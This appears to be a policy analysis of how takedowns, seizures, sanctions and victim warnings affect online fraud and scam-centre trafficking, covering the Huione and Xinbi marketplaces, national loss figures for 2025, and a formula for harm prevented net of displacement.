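Managers can leave a raided compound without taking their workers. FBI agents interviewed dozens of former Shunda workers, but the two managers had gone to Cambodia. Managers who start again need new workers and may traffic more people to get them.

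In a hypothetical example, a raid frees all 500 trafficked workers in a compound, and the managers then traffic another 500 to a new site. The number of captives is the same, but 1,000 people have now been trafficked. The first 500 still benefit, because without the raid they might have remained captive for years. Counting only the money stolen from fraud victims would miss both the benefit to the freed workers and the harm to their replacements.

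In July 2026, the UN's International Organization for Migration reported a sharp rise in trafficking into Asian scam centres. According to The Straits Times, the agency estimates that up to 300,000 people work in the centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, many of whom had answered fake job adverts for educated English speakers. Part of the rise may come from centres replacing freed workers, but growth in the industry would also increase recruitment. Raids also bring victims to the agency's attention, so the number of known cases can rise even if trafficking doesn't.

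Blackout helped 2,200 workers return home, less than 1% of that estimate. Syndicates often take recruits' identity documents, so a freed worker may be stuck in a foreign country with no passport or other proof of identity. Police may treat that person as a suspect, as seems to have happened in the first count in Ghana. Trafficked workers who fear arrest have a reason to hide during a raid that could free them.

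Others may not get out at all, because a manager who expects a raid can move workers to another compound or sell them. The Associated Press reports that UNODC found traffickers also sell people into domestic servitude, forced begging and other forced labour. No published figures show how many workers face this because of a raid.

Police or aid organisations could make raid announcements more useful by following up six months later and reporting how many workers had reached home, how many were in detention and how many were at another scam centre.

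### The closure of Huione Guarantee

Scam centres in different countries can use the same marketplaces. On a guarantee marketplace, a seller pays a deposit before advertising, and an administrator holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* finds that sellers of phishing kits or malware usually paid deposits of a few thousand dollars on Huione Guarantee, a marketplace run by the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. Money launderers often had to pay $20,000 to $70,000. If a marketplace keeps a seller's deposit, starting again elsewhere is expensive.

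Huione Guarantee was the largest of these marketplaces, with $31 billion in activity before it closed. On May 1, 2025, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, identified Huione Group as a major money laundering concern and proposed to cut it off from American banks. On May 13, Telegram removed the channels of Huione Guarantee and its rival Xinbi Guarantee, whose sellers also offer deepfake technology.

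TRM Labs traced the money in the next few weeks and again in January 2026 for *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*.

| Marketplace | First weeks after the ban | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | From $30 million a day to $40 million, then back to $30 million | Down almost 100% |
| Tudou Guarantee | Up almost 70-fold | Down about 74%, with closure announced in January 2026 |
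| Xinbi Guarantee | Up almost 90% | Almost double its level before the ban by December 22 |

The ban had little immediate effect on Huione Guarantee. The marketplace's daily figure was $30 million both just before the ban and afterwards. TRM Labs correctly describes this as half the 2024 peak, but the fall from that peak happened before the ban.

Huione Guarantee bought 30% of Tudou Guarantee in 2024 and told its sellers to go there. Many of them kept the same wallets. TRM Labs concluded that Huione was probably merging with Tudou or operating through it, so Tudou's early growth looks more like Huione continuing under another name than sellers moving to a rival.

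Telegram banned Huione and Xinbi on the same day. Xinbi soon returned under its old Telegram name, while Huione couldn't recover its accounts. TRM Labs thinks the old name helped Xinbi keep its customers. But FinCEN had also targeted Huione and not Xinbi, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from Huione losing its name and how much from it losing access to banks.

Xinbi probably gained many of Huione's customers, as Hansa gained AlphaBay's customers in the drug trade. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* reports that criminals moved to Xinbi after the action against Huione, and that the two shared some customers. But some of Xinbi's growth could have happened without the ban.

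Xinbi doesn't seem to have replaced Huione on its own. Doubling would have made up for the loss of Huione's $30 million a day only if Xinbi was already taking in $30 million a day before the ban. Steady growth from there to $60 million a day by December 22 would have brought in about $10 billion over those 224 days. TRM Labs had traced only $8.9 billion into Xinbi's wallets over their whole history, so Xinbi must have started from a lower level.

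TRM Labs found that a growing number of smaller marketplaces took over part of the rest of the trade, and the firm may have missed some Xinbi wallets. The data suggest that much of the trade moved and became less concentrated, but they don't show how much stopped.

Parts of Huione seem to have outlasted its marketplace. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized a cloud account with back-end systems for Huione's subsidiaries. On the same day, FinCEN proposed extending its restrictions to H-Pay Service, a company it considers part of the group.

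### The action against Xinbi Guarantee

Xinbi had more than a year to prepare for another ban. From June 2025 it promoted a separate messaging app, SafeW, and its own payment app, XinbiPay. According to TRM Labs, its service on SafeW had about 18,600 subscribers in late January 2026, compared with 346,000 on Telegram. Most users apparently saw little reason to move to the backup while the Telegram service still worked.

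On September 9, 2026, the United States announced sanctions on Xinbi and the companies behind both apps. A court had authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and authorities took $52.8 million from 52 wallets. Two of those wallets, which held $12 million, collected payments from sellers. Xinbi's main channel was gone that day. Reddick reports that more than 4,600 sellers had been using the marketplace the week before.

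The action went further than Telegram's 2025 ban because it hit the channels, the money and the backup apps at the same time. This approach is close to Barnes's advice to force as many changes on offenders as possible. Sellers who have just lost money may also hesitate to leave another deposit with Xinbi.

Still, the $52.8 million seized was small compared with Xinbi's trade. The Treasury says the marketplace had processed over $24 billion since about 2022. That averages roughly $14 million a day, so the seizure equalled less than four days' trade. But most of that trade was customers' money passing through, so the loss may have been much larger relative to Xinbi's own earnings.

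Xinbi responded by announcing a move from Tether's USDT, a cryptocurrency whose issuer can freeze it, to one that is harder to seize. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that very difficult. Elliptic had helped the Secret Service with the seizure, so it isn't neutral.

No published figures seem to compare Xinbi's trade before and after September 9. A fall in USDT payments to its known wallets alone wouldn't show that the trade had stopped, because customers could be using the new currency or another marketplace. Tracing companies would have to follow the sellers, for instance by checking whether wallets that once paid deposits to Xinbi now pay them to its rivals.

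Launderers' fees would be another useful measure, because scam centres that struggle to find a launderer they trust will probably have to pay more. If the fee rises from 10% to 20%, a gang keeps $80 of every $100 it steals instead of $90. But the victim still loses $100, so closing a marketplace protects people only if lower profits or slower payments lead gangs to commit less fraud.

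## Loss figures and estimates of harm prevented

Reported fraud losses rose in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in 2025, despite thousands of takedowns. Even a very successful takedown would change a national total by much less than it normally changes in a year, so these increases aren't good evidence that takedowns fail.

### Losses in 2025

The latest full-year totals come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) and the Australian National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026).

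| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in 2025 | $20.9 billion | £1.28 billion | A$2.18 billion |
| Change from 2024 | +26% | +4% | +7.8% |
| Coverage | Internet crime complaints to the FBI | Payment fraud recorded by banks and card companies | Scam reports to five organisations |

The totals measure different things. The FBI's total covers internet crime in general, with fraud making up about 85%, and includes almost $1.6 billion in losses from people outside the United States. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, gets its figures from its members, so they can include victims who never contacted the police. Its total includes money that banks later recovered. UK Finance also counts cases by card or account instead of by person, so someone who loses money from two cards counts as two of its 4.06 million cases.

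The longer trends differ too. US losses have roughly tripled since 2021, when they were $6.9 billion. Australian losses peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022, and the 2025 total was 29.7% below that, according to the ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* reports that losses recorded by the centre's Scamwatch service fell 17% in early 2026, but these are only a small share of the national total.

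The FBI has also started to tag complaints that mention AI. In 2025, 22,364 complaints had the tag, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. Investment fraud accounted for about 70% of those losses. Because the tag depends on the complaint mentioning AI, it misses victims who never suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages, and it probably includes people who put money into fake AI companies. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, so the true figure for AI-enabled fraud could be many times higher. There is no comparable figure from earlier years to show a trend.

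### Under-reporting, delay and changed definitions

In an Australian government survey for 2024–25, about 71% of people who had experienced a scam had been in touch with an authority about it. Recorded losses wouldn't necessarily be much higher if the rest had reported, because many of them probably lost little or nothing. But some victims of romance scams stay silent out of shame, and they can lose a great deal.

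Reports also arrive late. Someone who pays into a fake investment throughout 2025 and discovers the fraud in 2026 is missing from the 2025 total. Good police work can even raise recorded losses, because some victims file a complaint only after officers warn them about a fraud they hadn't noticed.

The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so if a phisher steals an employee's password and uses it to divert an invoice payment, the loss may appear under business email compromise instead of phishing. Phishing accounts for 191,561 complaints but only about 1% of losses. A takedown of a phishing service could therefore prevent large losses without much change in the phishing category.

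Australia's scam loss figures have changed in ways that are hard to correct for. The exchange that supplies the banks' data no longer discloses which banks contribute, so an increase could come from more fraud or more banks reporting. Losses outside the five main scam types rose by A$290 million in 2025, almost twice the increase in the total, while investment and romance scam losses fell. Scammers may have changed their methods, or organisations may have sorted the reports differently. The previous year's edition also left out about 27,000 bank reports with losses because the data exceeded a spreadsheet's row limit.

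### Why one takedown disappears in a national total

Suppose a single, enormous criminal service causes 5% of the losses in the FBI's total, or about $1 billion a year. A takedown that cut its activity by 30% for six weeks would prevent about $36 million in losses. That would make the operation well worth doing, but nobody could see its effect in the annual figures, because the FBI's total rose by $4.3 billion in 2025, nearly 120 times as much.

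A fall in total losses is poor evidence that takedowns work. Australian scam losses fell after 2022, but phone companies were also blocking more scam calls and banks were adding checks. To measure the effect of taking down one fraud service, researchers would need weekly figures for losses linked to that service and to the rivals its criminal customers might switch to.

### Calculating the harm prevented

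If those figures were available, the calculation would be simple:

harm prevented = *f* × *t* × *L* − *D* − *C*

Here *f* is the fall in activity as a fraction of the normal level, *t* is the number of weeks the fall lasts, and *L* is what victims normally lose in a week (the number of crimes times the average loss). *D* is the displaced harm, and *C* is the cost of the operation plus harm to bystanders.

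The December 2022 booter seizures reduced attacks for six weeks at most. A 30% fall lasting six weeks prevents the equivalent of 1.8 weeks of normal activity (0.30 × 6), or about 3.5% of a year's activity. For a fraud that takes $1 million a week, the same reduction would save victims $1.8 million if no crime moved elsewhere.

Displacement can shrink that benefit or reverse it. Let *s* be the share of the prevented activity that moves elsewhere, and *h* the ratio of the harm it does there to the harm it did before. The benefit before costs is then *f* × *t* × *L* × (1 − *s* × *h*), which reaches zero when *s* × *h* = 1. The table applies this formula to the same fraud.

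| Scenario | Weeks of losses prevented | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|
| One takedown, no displacement | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Half moves, equally harmful | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| Half moves, twice as harmful | 0 | 0% |
| Three-quarters moves, twice as harmful | −0.9 | −1.7% |
| Four takedowns a year, no displacement | 7.2 | 13.8% |
| Four takedowns, half moves, equally harmful | 3.6 | 6.9% |
| Four takedowns, each half as effective as the last, no displacement | 3.4 | 6.5% |

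The cost of a takedown matters most when the target is small. If an international operation costs $300,000, it easily pays for itself against a fraud that takes $1 million a week. Against one that takes $100,000 a week, it saves only $180,000. Average losses per victim also leave out harm that isn't financial. The FBI referred 38 of the fraud victims it warned in 2025 to a specialist for suicide intervention.

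### Official estimates of money saved

The National Anti-Scam Centre estimates that its website takedowns in 2025 prevented A$89.4 million in losses. It referred more than 8,400 web addresses to a removal service, which got 89.6% of them removed. The centre based its estimate on the average reported loss per reported address, which works out at about A$11,900 for each removed site.

The centre seems to have assumed no displacement. It also appears to have assumed that a removed site would have gone on to take about as much money as a typical reported site had already taken. A site found on its first day might have taken far more, and one found late might have had no one left to defraud. If two-thirds of the scammers replaced their sites with equally successful ones, the saving would be about A$30 million.

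British figures raise similar doubts. UK Finance says a specialist bank-funded police unit saved £273 million in 2025, compared with £64.9 million the year before. The 2025 figure is more than a quarter of the unit's reported savings since 2004. A few exceptional cases may explain the increase, but a figure that can quadruple in a year is a weak basis for comparing methods.

### Stopping the payment

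Banks can interrupt a fraud without knowing which website the victim saw. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police about a suspicious payment, which delays it. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025 from 12,034 calls, or about £4,900 per call. Customers who transfer money on a phone don't deal with branch staff. Australian banks are introducing an automatic check, Confirmation of Payee, that warns customers before they pay if the recipient's name doesn't match the account.

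Speed matters once a victim has sent money. In 2025 an FBI team tried to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The amount stopped was only about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI, and the team presumably acts where it has a realistic chance of recovering the money.

A freeze can also protect later targets, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. One small, well-documented example began in March 2025, when the team froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank recalled it.

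Since late 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending them money. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses the rules covered. Across all such fraud in 2025, banks returned £354.3 million, or 61% of losses, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

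A refund moves the loss from the victim to the bank, and the fraudster still has the money. It prevents harm as the formula defines it only if it leads banks to stop more payments. Losses to this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (breakdown in Payment Expert, 2026). This is discouraging, but losses might have risen more without the rules, and some of the rise may reflect more reporting, since people have a stronger reason to report a fraud when they can get their money back. UK Finance, which represents the banks that pay the refunds, argues that refunds aren't stopping fraud and that technology companies should share the cost.

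Criminal businesses that take card payments are also vulnerable because they rely on payment providers. Collier and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Damon McCoy and others for the observation that online criminal markets often depend on a few such central services. Visa's stricter rules for merchants in 2011 probably contributed to the long decline in spam. But fraudsters who collect cryptocurrency don't need a merchant account, and more than half of the losses in the FBI's total came from complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency.

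The nearest equivalents for cryptocurrency are the exchanges and cash machines where victims buy it. Australia's financial intelligence agency limited cash deposits at cryptocurrency machines to A$5,000. In Tasmania, police found that the 15 biggest users of these machines were all scam victims. They had lost A$2.5 million in total, including about A$900,000 through the machines. Almost two-thirds of their losses would have occurred even if the machines had been banned, and the victims might have paid the rest another way.

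### Warning identified victims

In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments. Of these, 78% didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the operation saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 per person. One man was about to withdraw $750,000 from his pension, and another victim was about to sell her house.

The FBI can't know what everyone else would have paid. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious on their own. But even if the true saving were half the estimate, it would be $30,000 per person contacted. The FBI could test its figure by comparing later payments from people it reached with payments from similar victims it tried to contact but couldn't.

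A warning still protects the victim even if the scammers open a new site, as do the notices on the seized Brooklyn sites. Displacement remains possible, since a scammer who loses one victim has more time for others. The victim also has to believe the warning. The FBI alerted the public twice in 2025 about criminals impersonating its own complaint centre, so a suspicious person might reasonably ignore a real call.

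Police raids can reveal whom scammers have targeted. After police raided a scam call centre in Manila, Australian officers found contact details for its targets, and the National Anti-Scam Centre sent warnings to more than 5,000 people. After a June 2025 police raid on a call centre in Bangkok, it also notified nearly 2,000 potential victims.

### Duties on phone companies and platforms

Australian phone companies, which have worked under an anti-scam code since 2020, reported blocking about 493 million scam calls and 154 million scam texts in 2025. Like counts of seized domains, these counts are a poor measure of harm. Scamwatch received 62% fewer reports of scam texts that year, but losses from scam texts rose from A$14.0 million to A$17.9 million because a few victims lost very large sums.

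The results for phone calls look better, with losses down by almost a third to A$72.5 million and reports 74% below their 2021 level. But over the same year, losses from scams that began online rose by A$28 million, offsetting about four-fifths of the A$35 million fall for phone calls. Some scammers may have moved from phones to social media, or online scams may have been growing anyway.

That is an argument for giving online platforms similar duties. UK Finance found that 66% of authorised push payment cases in Britain began online, but those cases caused little more than 30% of the losses, according to City AM. Even perfect screening by platforms would therefore not prevent most of the losses. In one trial, intelligence from the banks helped a large platform detect 30% more fraudulent adverts.

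Australia passed a law in February 2025 that will put duties on banks, phone companies and platforms. More than a year later it still wasn't operating, as the Financial Rights Legal Centre complained in *Wrong direction*, so the 2025 losses can't be used to judge it.

### Where losses may have moved

Britain's figures also fit displacement between types of fraud. Unauthorised fraud, mostly with stolen card details, fell by about £37 million in 2025, while authorised fraud rose by about £92 million. Within authorised fraud, losses to impersonation scams and fake invoices reached record lows. So did CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a company's boss, even though AI has made voices easier to imitate. Investment, romance and purchase scams reached record highs. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports a 40% increase for investment fraud.

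Banks have become better at stopping criminals who use a customer's account without permission, so criminals have reason to get the customer to pay instead. But authorised fraud grew by more than twice as much as unauthorised fraud shrank, so displacement can't explain all the growth unless the new frauds were also more profitable.

In Australia, cryptocurrency overtook bank transfers as the payment method with the highest losses reported to Scamwatch. Losses fell by 11% among people aged 65 and over but rose in every age group under 55. Scammers may have turned to younger people if warnings and bank checks had protected older ones. But in the United States, losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 59%, so there is no general move towards younger victims.

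Displacement between countries is even harder to establish. Australian losses fell by about A$1.1 billion (about US$0.7 billion at typical exchange rates) between 2022 and 2024, while US losses rose by US$6.3 billion. Even if scammers had made up the entire Australian decline by stealing from Americans, that would explain only about a ninth of the US increase.

### The costs of a takedown

A takedown company told Hutchings and colleagues that about 20% of hosting providers delete an entire hacked website instead of just the phishing page. This could do more harm if the site belongs to a hospital. Two interviewees said that mistaken takedowns of legitimate sites were extremely rare, but seven others described them as a real side effect. Some companies had asked for the removal of their own marketing sites because they didn't recognise them.

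Mistaken takedowns can take a long time to undo. US authorities seized Dajaz1, a music site that had permission to host its songs, and returned it only after a long legal dispute. Some people also misuse the system deliberately, for example to remove a competitor's site or silence a critic, and a false request takes almost no effort to send.

Takedowns can also deprive police of intelligence, because an investigator secretly watching a market for stolen data learns nothing more from it once another force closes it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets child abuse images removed, at one stage waited several days before requesting removals so that police could collect evidence. With fraud, each day of waiting means more victims, so the delay is justified only if the evidence is worth more than those victims lose.

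A request to a foreign police force also takes its officers away from local cases. Some police have tried to save time by threatening hosting companies with prosecution. Hutchings and colleagues warn that this leads companies to insist on court orders in future, which slows down everyone's requests.

### Whether to keep repeating takedowns

The argument for repeating takedowns is that their short effects add up. In the table above, four takedowns a year prevent almost 14% of a fraud's annual losses if none of the activity moves, although each takedown's effect lasts only six weeks. Collier and colleagues add that a market's infrastructure may depend on a few administrators whom police can put under pressure. Tycoon2FA had almost vanished from Microsoft's data by July 2026, so a service can decline long after the first seizure. Gangs also lose any assets seized from scam centres, even if the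 centres reopen.

The case against repeated takedowns is that each may have less effect than the last. The second wave of booter seizures had no statistically significant effect, and all of its targets came back. If each takedown is half as effective as the one before, the fourth in the table prevents less than two days of normal losses, at roughly the same cost as the first. Repetition also gives operators practice at rebuilding and may push their customers towards stronger competitors.

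It makes sense to compare the next takedown with the best other use of the same staff. Suppose a team could carry out another seizure that would save victims $500,000, after accounting for fraud that moves elsewhere, or spend the time contacting 20 victims identified from a server it already holds. If each warning saves half of what the FBI estimates, the calls would save $600,000. But police in Brooklyn got victims' addresses from a seized mail server, and Australian police got theirs from a raid, so a team that gave up seizures to concentrate on warnings could soon run out of people to warn.
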